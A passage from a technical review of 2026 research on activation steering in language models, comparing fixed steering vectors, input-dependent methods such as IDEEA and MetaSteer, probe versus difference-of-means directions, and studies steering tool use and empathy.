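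*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests a method that keeps the directions along which the target concept varies and suppresses those it shares with other classes, such as topic and writing style. On emotion, it improved on the next best steering method by 13 to 27 per cent across three models. If emotion vectors owed their effect mainly to unrelated components, suppressing those components should have weakened the steering. The ordinary difference of means does seem to pick up unwanted material, but in these tests that material interfered with the emotion and was not the source of the effect.

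## The case that the right direction changes with the input

A steering vector shifts every activation in the same direction, wherever the activation starts. This makes sense if the attribute varies along a straight line, but if it varies along a curve, the shift that raises it at one point may do nothing at another, and may produce activations that no ordinary text would. Several groups suspect that this is why fixed vectors are unreliable. They think the model represents the attribute well enough, but researchers need a rule that chooses the shift for each input.

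### Points on a circle

Suppose that activations have two entries and that an attribute corresponds to an angle θ, so that ordinary text produces only activations of the form (cos θ, sin θ), which lie at distance 1 from the origin. The difference of means between items at 90 degrees and items at 0 degrees is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding half of this vector to an item at 0 degrees gives (0.5, 0.5). The angle is now 45 degrees, as intended, but the point is only 0.71 from the origin. The later layers were not trained on such activations, so their response is hard to predict.

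For a small push, the best direction at angle θ is the tangent (−sin θ, cos θ). If the researcher scales the vector to length one, its effect on the attribute is its dot product with the tangent, cos(θ − 45°).

| Item's angle | Best direction | Push along the circle | Push away from the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| 90° | (−1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 135° | (−0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
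| 180° | (0, −1) | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The same vector works at 45 and 90 degrees, has no effect at 135, and has the opposite of the intended effect at 180. No fixed vector would work at every angle. Rotating each activation by the same amount would work, but a rotation shifts different activations in different directions.

A probe that uses this vector as its weights has the same problem. It ranks items between 0 and 90 degrees in the correct order, but items between 180 and 270 degrees in reverse order.

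However, an item is anti-steerable only if the curve turns more than 90 degrees between the point where the researcher computed the vector and the item. If every item lies between 0 and 90 degrees, the effect never falls below 0.71. Choi and Weber found only modest curvature among emotions, which might explain weak effects and garbled text but hardly explains reversals.

### Curved beliefs about numbers

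The clearest example of a curve comes from a numerical task. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. It had therefore inferred the mean and standard deviation, which is a belief in the Bayesian sense. When the researchers held the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line.

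Linear probes distinguished the nine means with 87 per cent accuracy at the earliest layer and 99 per cent at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became steadily less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve.

The researchers then tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. They subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average activation for 700 and added half the difference in the last layer. The mean of the model's predictions reached 500, but the predictions were spread much too widely. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

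The widening is not inevitable, even for a straight push. The logits of an exact normal distribution are −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives

½ [−(x − 300)²/2σ² − (x − 700)²/2σ²] = −(x − 500)²/2σ² + constant

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Apart from a rescaling step, logits are a linear function of the last layer's activations. Had the model represented both distributions exactly, the straight push should therefore have come close to working. The curvature that matters here may come from how this model approximates the distributions, perhaps in their tails, and a different model might not share it.

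The model also produces wide predictions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about what the numbers now represent. Steering in a straight line may have left the model in a similar state.

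This experiment supports the idea that a fixed vector has side effects when the representation is curved. It does not show a vector backfiring, since the mean moved as intended. The experiment would be hard to repeat with emotions or ordinary beliefs, because nobody knows the true scale along which they vary.

### Emotions in stories

In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers used text closer to natural language. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights compressed to four bits, read short stories and rate them after each sentence for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. When the hero of one story fell into a hole, the happiness rating dropped, and it recovered after he rescued the creatures trapped there. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story,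 with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for sadness, but also raised those for anger and lowered those for happiness. To predict such side effects, Bigelow and colleagues mapped the six emotions using the model's own ratings. The closer two emotions were on the map, the more steering towards one raised the ratings for the other, with a correlation of 0.65. For genres, the correlation was 0.42. Happiness and surprise formed one cluster, and the other four emotions formed a second. On average, steering towards an emotion did not raise the ratings for emotions in the other cluster.

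Overlapping straight directions can also produce these side effects, so the side effects are not evidence of a curve. Suppose each emotion has a straight direction with two components, for pleasantness and intensity, and that sadness is (−0.9, −0.4), anger (−0.8, 0.6) and happiness (0.9, 0.4). Adding the sadness vector changes the reading for anger by 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48 and the reading for happiness by −0.81 − 0.16 = −0.97. The success of the linear probes fits this explanation.

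The rise in anger isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sadder story may well be an angrier one. Vectors computed as a difference of means affected other emotions less than probe weights did, but their largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller. Probe weights did nothing when added at one layer, because later layers undid the change. They worked only when the researchers added them across seven layers.

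### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the overlap between concept directions. The hypothesis keeps the assumption that each concept has one fixed direction, but drops the assumption that concepts which can vary independently have directions at right angles to one another. A space with d dimensions has room for only d such directions, and a model presumably represents many more concepts than that, so some of their directions must overlap.

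Let r be an item's activation, and let r_c be an activation that would lead to a fluent answer expressing the target concept c. The ideal push for this item is the difference between them. Gao and colleagues write it as a sum over concepts:

v_d = r_c − r = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is how much that concept changes. Several concepts usually change at once, because a fluent answer about something new also differs in wording and topic. The line along v_d is the axis of the cylinder. Each term in the sum has a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it, and the parts at right angles must cancel, since the total lies on the axis.

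This cancellation follows from algebra and holds for any set of vectors. The hypothesis adds a claim about steering vectors that miss the axis, as a vector averaged over other items almost always will. On this account, a vector's deviation from the axis matters mostly within the plane defined by the sideways part of the target concept and the main sideways direction of all the other concepts. If the deviation favours the target concept over the others combined, it falls in a "sensitive sector" and the target concept appears sooner. Otherwise, the other concepts delay or suppress the target concept. Because items differ in their mixture of concepts, their axes and sectors also differ, so the same vector can help on one item and fail on another.

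A researcher can measure how far a vector deviates from an item's axis but cannot tell from v_d and the vector whether the deviation will help, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference. For example, if three concepts have directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, then a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so a₁ equals 3a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃. The difference vector is therefore the same whether only the first concept changes or all three change a great deal.

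Gao and colleagues tested these ideas on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, such as "C/C++ syntax", mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat. They recorded how strongly they had to steer each item before the concept appeared, then checked whether items with similar difference vectors needed similar strengths. In Gemma, they found almost no relationship (correlation −0.034).

The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does a simpler account in which the later layers determine how sensitive an item is to a push. That was the case in the earlier two-dimensional example, where the activation difference did not show how sensitive an item was. Noise in the measured strengths could also hide a real correlation. If the result holds, though, it is hard to explain with a smooth curve like the circle, where two items with the same difference vector lie at the same place and should respond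 alike.

The researchers also tested for the cylinder more directly. For each item, they optimised 20 vectors of increasing length to make the model write a target answer. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane, then measured the loss, which is high when the target answer is unlikely. The table compares Gemma's results with those for randomly chosen axes and planes.

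| Range of the average loss | Optimised directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Around the plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The direction of the deviation affects the loss more than it does in a random plane, but only about a twelfth as much as the position along the axis does. The averages include sideways pushes of length zero, which lowers the measured effect of direction, and the effect may be larger on single items. In one example, steering with an unfavourable deviation produced the concept at moderate strength but lost it at higher strength, while a favourable deviation kept it throughout. Still, an average effect this small seems unlikely to be the main reason why a third of items move the wrong way.

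In another experiment, the researchers gradually removed the part of a steering vector at right angles to each test item's axis. The concept then appeared only at higher multipliers, and the text also stayed coherent up to higher multipliers. The gain in coherence could be because removing part of a vector shortens it. The need for higher multipliers to express the concept suggests that the removed part had helped to express it, despite being at right angles to the item's axis. Gao and colleagues also use the axis to explain why directional agreement predicts steerability, since training differences that agree should give a vector closer to a new item's axis. They call the hypothesis a conceptual framework that researchers cannot verify directly, and they did not test it on emotions or beliefs.

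### Sentiment in different tones

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Du, Shi and colleagues measured how much of an item's sentiment lies along a shared direction. They had GPT-4o write a good and a bad outcome for each of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. GPT-4o wrote each outcome in eight styles, four for different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences, including specialists and children, which made 3,536 texts in all. For each event and style, they subtracted the bad outcome's activation from the good outcome's in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

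The average difference was nearly the same in every style. On events not used to compute it, the shared direction had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with the average difference across tones or audiences. But the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a single item's difference, a cosine of about 0.41 to 0.55. As in the case described earlier, each item's difference has a shared part and a larger part specific to that item, which here is 1.5 to 2.2 times as long.

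Some of the remainder depends on style. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone or audience of new events more often than when they shuffled the labels. The average remainders for the four tones also varied mainly in two dimensions, though four averages can vary in at most three. It is less clear how much of each item's remainder comes from style. The rest may reflect the event or the exact wording.

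The researchers also steered Llama towards a different tone. A GPT-4o judge preferred the steered text in 93 per cent of comparisons with controls, and the outcome stayed as good or bad as requested in 150 of 152 cases. This shows that tone can change without changing sentiment, but not that sentiment needs a different vector in each tone. Suppose that the activations for the good and bad versions of an event are

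e + t + s + q and e + t − s − q

where e represents the event, t the tone, s the shared sentiment and q the way this tone alters sentiment. Their difference is 2s + 2q, which is where the researchers found the effect of style. The tone vectors came from averages over good and bad outcomes, in which s and q both cancel and t remains. A direct test would steer the sentiment of formal texts with a vector computed from formal texts, and compare it with one computed from casual texts.

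### Choosing among several vectors

If the right direction depends on the input, a method that adapts to the input should outperform a fixed vector. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, which requires no training by gradient descent. It builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds a difference-of-means vector to the outputs of the attention heads where a probe predicts the attribute best. IDEEA replaces the single vector in each head with a small set of vectors.

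1. Sort the head's positive activations into a chosen number of clusters, between two and six, and do the same for its negative activations. Each cluster has a centre, the mean of its members.
2. Match every negative cluster with one positive cluster. Each match gives a vector from the negative centre to the positive one. Among all possible matchings, choose the one whose vectors point in the most similar directions.
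3. During generation, select one of these vectors for the current activation. The "min-perp" rule picks the vector with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, in order to preserve the activation's direction. The "nearest-cluster" rule finds the closest centre and uses the vector attached to it.

The main test was TruthfulQA, scored by how often answers were both true and informative. Wang and colleagues compared IDEEA with ITI, CAA and Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which replaces each activation with a combination of its projections.

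| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

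Min-perp improved on the unsteered models by 34.2 per cent on average and nearest-cluster by 28.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 for SEA, 16.2 for ITI and 10.8 for CAA. Much of min-perp's lead comes from Gemma2 2B, whose score doubled from a very low base. Over the other five models, min-perp's average gain is about 20 per cent, which is still above the two fixed vectors, CAA (12) and ITI (6), but no longer above SEA (21). SEA's good results also fit the case for input-dependent steering. Although Wang and colleagues class it as independent of the input because it applies the same projection every time, that projection shifts different activations by different vectors.

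It is less clear that the gains are in truthfulness. In Llama2 7B, min-perp lowered the share of true answers from 93.7 to 92.9 per cent and raised the share of informative ones from 63.0 to 84.8 per cent, mostly by cutting refusals from 37 to 8 per cent of answers. In the other models, the share of true answers rose by one to five percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers form several groups, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single vector may push all answers towards refusal. But in their figures, ITI reduced refusals in Llama2 7B from 37 to 31 per cent, although their text describes an increase.

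IDEEA has one more setting to tune than ITI, and this extra flexibility could explain some of the improvement. The researchers chose all settings on separate questions from those used for scoring, so simple overfitting to the test is unlikely. More flexibility also did not help by itself. Letting each activation combine any negative cluster with any positive one lowered the score below the nearest-cluster score in all six models, by 0.033 on average. Letting the numbers of positive and negative clusters differ lowered it by a further 0.041.

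Neither variant, however, separates the effect of having several vectors from the effect of choosing the right one for the input. A better control would keep IDEEA's vectors and assign them to inputs at random, or apply the best one to every input. If either did as well as IDEEA, matching the vector to the input would not matter. On other tasks, a fixed vector often did about as well. When Llama3 8B divided money with a partner, ITI, which uses a fixed vector, increased the intended behaviours by 269 per cent on average, compared with 262 per cent for min-perp and 292 per cent for nearest-cluster.

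Input-dependent steering could clearly outperform a fixed vector even if the attribute does not lie on a curve. The clusters might differ in topic or style, each with its own straight direction, as the evidence for domain-specific truth directions suggests. Average scores also don't show whether IDEEA works on the items where a fixed vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

### Learning an intervention that depends on context

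*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of a representation. It changes the matrices that attention uses to decide which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to take from them. Each matrix W becomes

W′ = W + λABᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices learned in training. If z is the activation at a token, the change to that matrix's output is λzABᵀ, which depends on z. Attention then combines the changed outputs of many tokens, so the final effect depends on the whole context even though A and B stay fixed.

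Jafari and colleagues trained A and B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for thousands of concepts, then applied both to new concepts. Since the same weights serve every concept, only the input can determine which concept the model expresses. This makes MetaSteer more like training a model to follow steering instructions than adding a vector.

Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer with the best method for each benchmark, so the published scores do not measure its gain over a fixed vector. On AxBench, which tests steering towards many concepts, the best method was prompting. MetaSteer beat it in all six models. The smallest gain was from 1.53 to 1.59 out of 2, in Qwen3-4B, and the largest was from 0.97 to 1.62, in Llama-3.2-3B. On a personality benchmark, the two methods scored about the same.

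MetaSteer's greater flexibility could explain its improvement, and this is a much more serious possibility than it is for IDEEA. Even the smallest change of this kind to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, twice as many as a steering vector of that width, and MetaSteer changes four matrices in every layer. It also learns from a large set of preferences. Testing a fixed vector trained on the same preferences would show how much of the improvement comes from training. To isolate the effect of context, MetaSteer could be compared with a version that has the same number of parameters but applies the same shift to every input.

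The researchers also steered models towards five emotions in games about dividing money, and checked whether the models' behaviour changed in the direction reported for people. For each of 15 combinations of emotion and role, a method earned two points for a match and one for an ambiguous result. MetaSteer scored between 15 and 22 out of 30 and beat an earlier method on five of six models. Guessing the direction at random would earn 15 points on average, so most of these scores are modest.

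Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average shift in the activations with the CAA vector for 150 concepts. The two matched best for broad changes, such as the language or format of the answer, and less well for changes such as how an argument develops. This fits the view that a fixed vector suits some attributes better than others. But as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, a poor match with the CAA vector does not rule out that another fixed vector would work.

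## Whether a direction that can be read can also steer

Each explanation so far relies on linear probes at some point, but what a successful probe shows about steering depends on whether the direction that reads an attribute best is also the one that changes it best. If it is, a probe that works on new items is evidence that one steering vector could work on them too, and a vector that fails must have missed the right direction. If the two directions can differ, steering may barely work even when the probe is perfect. Lu's correctness probes showed that a probe can follow something other than its label, but the two directions could differ even if a probe followed exactly the right attribute.

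### Why the best probe and the difference of means diverge

Suppose again that activations have two entries. Positive items are on average 3 higher than negative ones in the first entry and 1 higher in the second, so the difference of means is Δ = (3, 1). Within each group, the entries vary independently with variances of 9 and 0.25, which are standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The first entry has the larger difference, but the noise is just as large. In the second entry, the difference is twice the noise, so a good probe should rely mostly on that. If both groups follow bell curves, the best weights are the mean differences divided by the variances:

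w = (3/9, 1/0.25) = (1/3, 4)

cos(w, Δ) = (1/3 × 3 + 4 × 1) / (4.01 × 3.16) ≈ 0.39

The best probe, w, and the difference of means, Δ, are therefore about 67 degrees apart, although both come from the same data for the same attribute. A random positive item scores higher than a random negative one 94 per cent of the time along w, but only 78 per cent of the time along Δ. The probe's weights filter out noise, and we have to undo that filtering to see how the attribute changes the activation. Multiplying each weight by the variance of its coordinate does this and gives back Δ, which is (3, 1).

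Adding Δ moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one. Adding a vector of the same length along w changes the activation by (0.26, 3.15). The first entry hardly changes, while the second ends up more than four standard deviations beyond the positive mean, a value that ordinary text would almost never produce.

Still, whether Δ steers better than a push along w depends on what the later layers respond to. If they respond only to the first entry, Δ has an effect of 3 and the push along w has an effect of 0.26. If they respond only to the second, the effects are 1 and 3.15. If they compute the attribute exactly as the best probe does, no push of that length has a larger effect than the one along w. We can only find out which case a model resembles by intervening on it.

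### Directions between the two

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured both uses along a continuous path from the best probe to the difference of means. The directions on the path are proportional to

w(ρ) = (Σ + ρI)⁻¹ Δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. A small ρ gives a direction close to the best probe. As ρ grows, the noise in Σ matters less and the direction approaches Δ. In the example, setting ρ to the average variance, 4.625, already raises the cosine with Δ from 0.39 to 0.91.

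They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B at a layer a little before the middle. The attributes were the truth of TruthfulQA answers and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Because a harder push changes more of everything, they compared all directions at the same side effect, measured on neutral sentences x as the average of

K(x) = Σₜ p(t|x) log [p(t|x) / p′(t|x)]

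where p and p′ are the probabilities of the next token t without and with steering.

Reading worked best with ρ near the average variance. At that setting, the probe ranked a random positive item above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time on held-out data, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for Δ. Steering worked best with ρ at 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to Δ. Braun had also found directions that separated the groups better than the difference of means, but had not tested them on new items. Sadeghi and Becker ran that test for other attributes and found that the direction that separated the groups better usually did not steer better.

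For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64 per cent of Δ's effect. For sentiment, it did about as well as Δ, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better. But the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. The table shows the results when the probe and the steering used the same texts. The two middle columns give ρ as a multiple of the average variance, with a range where several directions did about equally well.

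| Attribute and model | Best ρ for reading | Best ρ for steering | Steering effect at ρ = 1, relative to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 100–316 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1–3 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 3–10 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 32 | 100–316 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3–10 | 32–316 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 3 | 10 or more | 0.54 |

Directions nearer to Δ steered better in every row, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute in a separate test. The size of their advantage was much less consistent. In Gemma, a direction close to the best truthfulness probe steered better than Δ, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut Δ's effect by two-thirds.

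Assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δ predicts most of these results. Under this assumption, the effect of any other direction is proportional to its cosine with Δ, multiplied by how hard the researcher can push before reaching the permitted side effect. At the probe end of the path, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along Δ. Over the whole path, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher. On average, the later layers in these models therefore seem to respond more to the direction in which the groups differ than to the direction that best separates them.

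Reading and steering also differed when the researchers carried directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted to the two models' activations on neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, while Δ kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect, less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison somewhat favours probes, because accuracy can stay near 100 per cent even when separation falls sharply. Measured by d′, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their separation, still a larger share than Δ kept of its steering effect in nine of the 12 cases. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral ones.

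In the last experiment, the effect of one vector depended heavily on the item. The models answered 4,000 factual questions once in the ordinary way and five times with random sampling. Sadeghi and Becker then steered them towards "I don't know". Steering turned an additional 44 per cent of wrong answers into abstentions in Llama, 30 per cent in Qwen and 18 per cent in Gemma when the model had repeated the answer in at most two of the five samples. When the model had repeated it in at least four, the figures were 5, 4 and 2 per cent. A random direction had a much weaker effect, but it also changed the uncertain answers more, so part of the difference comes from the items rather than the vector. For this attribute, the best probe steered about as well as Δ in Qwen and Gemma.

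### Tool calls

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap when they tried to stop models from calling external tools unnecessarily. The models had to begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The researchers recorded activations at the marker before each heading and subtracted the mean for tool steps from the mean for reasoning steps. Adding this vector whenever a heading was due reduced Llama 3.1 70B's tool calls from 3.53 to 0.82 per mathematics question.

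On the same model, a linear probe perfectly distinguished upcoming "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings. But when steered along the probe's direction, the model still made 1.235 tool calls per question on held-out mathematics problems, compared with 0.235 when steered along the difference of means. GPT-4o wrote the transcripts used to find both directions, so the probe could succeed by recognising text that leads up to code, whether or not Llama itself would have called a tool there.

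The vector did more than suppress the word "Code". In Llama 3.1 8B, it still reduced tool calls by 64 per cent when the format had no headings. However, a vector computed from the format without headings reduced calls in the original format by only 16 per cent.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a related gap between reading and steering. Setting every activation to the same position along a tool-use direction raised the number of calls steadily as that position increased, but gave less control than adding the vector. This suggests that the position does not fully determine the decision to call a tool, since setting it high enough should then have worked just as well. However, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of which tool to call can be both read and steered.

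### Empathy as a test case

Several groups have steered emotions successfully, but findings on empathy differ. Two of the main studies use EPITOME, a scheme for rating replies to people seeking support online. It gives each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for warmth ("emotional reactions"), expressed understanding of the person's experience ("interpretations") and questions about that experience ("explorations").

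In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) asks separately whether a probe can read empathy, whether steering changes automated scores, and whether people notice the change. Jisun tested warmth and understanding in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Probes could read both in all three models. On held-out items, the means of high- and low-empathy examples were 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations apart. They were still 0.7 to 1.1 apart after Jisun removed what a separate text-similarity model could predict from the wording.

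Jisun scored the steered replies with a trained EPITOME classifier and two language models as judges. Each first had to pass a positive control, a comparison that should show a difference. All three easily distinguished replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones by their warmth, but their scores for understanding disagreed. For a finer control, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies in which only one reply per pair named the person's particular experience. The classifier gave that reply the higher score for understanding in only 11 pairs, a result that chance could easily produce.

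Steering towards understanding left the classifier's score flat. Given the control, the classifier might have missed a real change, so the flat score is uninformative about whether the readable direction had an effect. Steering towards warmth raised the warmth score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Jisun reports that these gains are 26, 8 and 4 per cent of the difference between replies to emotional and neutral prompts, and calls the control partial at most. But four-fifths of the steered prompts were already emotional, so the percentages do not measure how much of the possible improvement steering achieved. Gemma's warmth scores were close to their maximum, which may be why they rose so little.

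Steering towards understanding changed the text substantially, but random vectors of the same length changed it about as much, so the amount of change did not indicate how empathetic the text was.

Six volunteers provided the human ratings, and they too had to pass a control. Jisun wrote eight pairs of replies, with one reply in each meant to be warmer, and the volunteers picked that reply in only 23 of 42 choices, excluding ties. They did no better on eight pairs meant to differ in understanding (21 of 47). When they compared steered and unsteered replies from Qwen, they chose the steered one as warmer 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, with 19 ties. Since the volunteers had failed to distinguish pairs written to differ, this result does not show that people would miss a change in warmth from steering. The problem may have been the control pairs rather than the volunteers.

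This failure is unusual among human studies of steering. Diallo and colleagues ran a much larger study and found an average correlation of 0.78 between human and automated ratings of text quality, though individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. Banayeeanzade and colleagues rated pairs of outputs themselves and broadly agreed with their automated judge, but found smaller differences between methods.

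Removing a direction can also reveal an effect that adding it does not. When Jisun deleted the understanding direction from every layer of Gemma, the classifier's score for understanding fell from 0.31 to 0.11, a drop as large as the gap between its scores for emotional and neutral prompts. The replies also shrank from about 100 words to 66. Controlling for length removed most of the drop in the GPT-4o judge's scores but hardly changed the drop in the classifier's. Deleting directions had no such effect in the other two models, though those tests used only 15 prompts.

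### Several axes of empathy

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. They computed a vector for each of the three EPITOME scales in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and added it at layer 15 while the models replied to 200 posts. At a multiplier of 1, every vector raised the classifier score for its own scale in every model. The gains were 0.08 to 0.12 for warmth, 0.16 to 0.35 for understanding and 0.05 to 0.57 for questions.

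The vectors also changed the other scores. In Llama, steering towards questions lowered warmth by 0.23. The warmth and understanding vectors had cosines of −0.25 to −0.32, and the questions and understanding vectors had cosines of −0.45 to −0.53, so adding one tends to partly subtract the other. Much of this opposition came from the choice of examples. When Ha and colleagues matched positive and negative examples on the other two scales, the cosines in Llama weakened from about −0.4 to between −0.12 and −0.14, and steering still worked. In the same comparison, the loss of warmth when steering towards questions shrank from 0.12 to 0.05. Better-matched examples might therefore give more independent control than the study's title suggests.

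A prompt can change empathy mostly through directions other than the empathy vectors. Telling the models to act as a cynical person lowered the warmth score by 0.39 to 0.74, more than subtracting the warmth vector did. But across all the personas tested, the three empathy vectors together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the squared change in activations. Three random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would account for about 0.07 per cent, so the personas do move the activations along the empathy directions to some extent. Most of the change is in other directions, and some of that may affect empathy too.

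### Steering at selected positions

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, argue that empathy steering works best at the layer and tokens where the behaviour originates. To find this location in Llama 3.1 8B, they used short prompts that could end in a caring or an uncaring word, such as "devastating" or "fine" after news of a flood. They estimated how much the preference for the caring word would change if they copied activations from the caring version into the uncaring one. Based on these estimates, they added a difference-of-means vector at layers 2 and 3, over the last 15 tokens.

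Three people rated the replies from 1 to 5. Single replies steered at the selected positions averaged 3.53 overall, compared with 2.76 for steering everywhere, 2.54 for no steering and 2.20 for an instruction in the prompt. Chebrolu and colleagues report significant advantages over steering everywhere and over the prompt, but report none over the unsteered model, the comparison that would show whether steering helped. Each condition had only 10 to 46 replies.

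Their results for longer conversations are weaker evidence than they appear. The share of positive replies rose from 33 per cent in the baseline to about 78 per cent both with steering and in conversations where neither reply was steered, so steering cannot explain the gain. Some steered replies were also far too warm for the occasion, because a fixed vector adds warmth regardless of the situation. Told only that someone was sledding with roommates, the model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

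### What could explain the different verdicts

Jisun measured much the same thing for warmth as Ha and colleagues did, but the two described it differently. The table shows the gains on the 0-to-2 classifier scale.

| Model | Jisun, strongest steering | Ha and colleagues, multiplier 1 | Ha and colleagues, multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
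| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Ha and colleagues call empathy steerable because the score consistently moves in the intended direction. Jisun compares the size of the movement with a natural difference and concludes that control is unreliable. Because they use different standards, their titles suggest a larger difference in the data than there is.

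The studies do conflict on understanding. Jisun's scores stayed flat, while those of Ha and colleagues rose by as much as 1.36, in Mistral at a multiplier of 2. The examples used to compute the directions are a more likely cause than the strength or layer of steering. Ha and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of human replies, whereas Jisun recorded them just before the model would write its own next reply. Jisun also tried a direction computed from the tokens of generated replies, which had little effect, but the model had written all of those replies under the same instruction to be empathetic, so they may have differed little in empathy. Weak steering cannot explain Jisun's flat scores, because the strongest push was more than three times as long as the difference of means. The layer cannot explain the conflict in Llama, because both studies steered it at layer 15.

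The increase that Ha and colleagues found may not reflect better understanding either. One reply whose score rose from 0 to 2 merely agreed with a cheerful post about lying on the grass. Their second judge, GPT-5-mini, recorded almost no gain in understanding, but it had already given unsteered replies 1.75 to 1.88 out of 2, so the scores had little room to rise. They could have fallen much further, but when the researchers subtracted the vector, the judge's scores dropped only slightly for Llama and rose slightly for the other two models.

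A researcher who steers only at the layer where a probe works best can underestimate how steerable an attribute is. Jisun mainly chose layers by how well the attribute could be read from them after allowing for wording, which for warmth in Llama meant layer 5. Steering there had no effect, and the gain of 0.11 appeared only at layer 10. Ha and colleagues instead chose layers by testing where steering worked, and they also found that adding the warmth vector to Llama's earliest layers did little at a multiplier of 1.

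Chebrolu and colleagues' comparison changes too much at once to show whether selecting token positions would help. Their version of steering everywhere adds a vector from layer 2 or 3 to all 32 layers, which makes the total push much larger and applies the vector at layers where it may have a different meaning. Jisun's "global" steering adds a vector at only one layer, so the poor result from steering all 32 layers is weak evidence about Jisun's method. A fair test would vary only the token positions, keep the layer, the vector and the side effect on neutral text the same, and use raters who had first passed a control like Jisun's.

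## Whether failed transfer comes from the vector or from the target item

When a vector built on one set of questions fails on another, the cause may be the vector or the new questions. The vector may contain too little of the attribute, or a version of it that exists only in the first set. It's also possible that no vector works well on the new questions, for instance because the model's answers to them are already firm, as were the answers that resisted Sadeghi and Becker's vector for "I don't know". Testing one vector on one new dataset can't separate these possibilities, but testing several vectors on several datasets can narrow them down.

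### Transfer matrices

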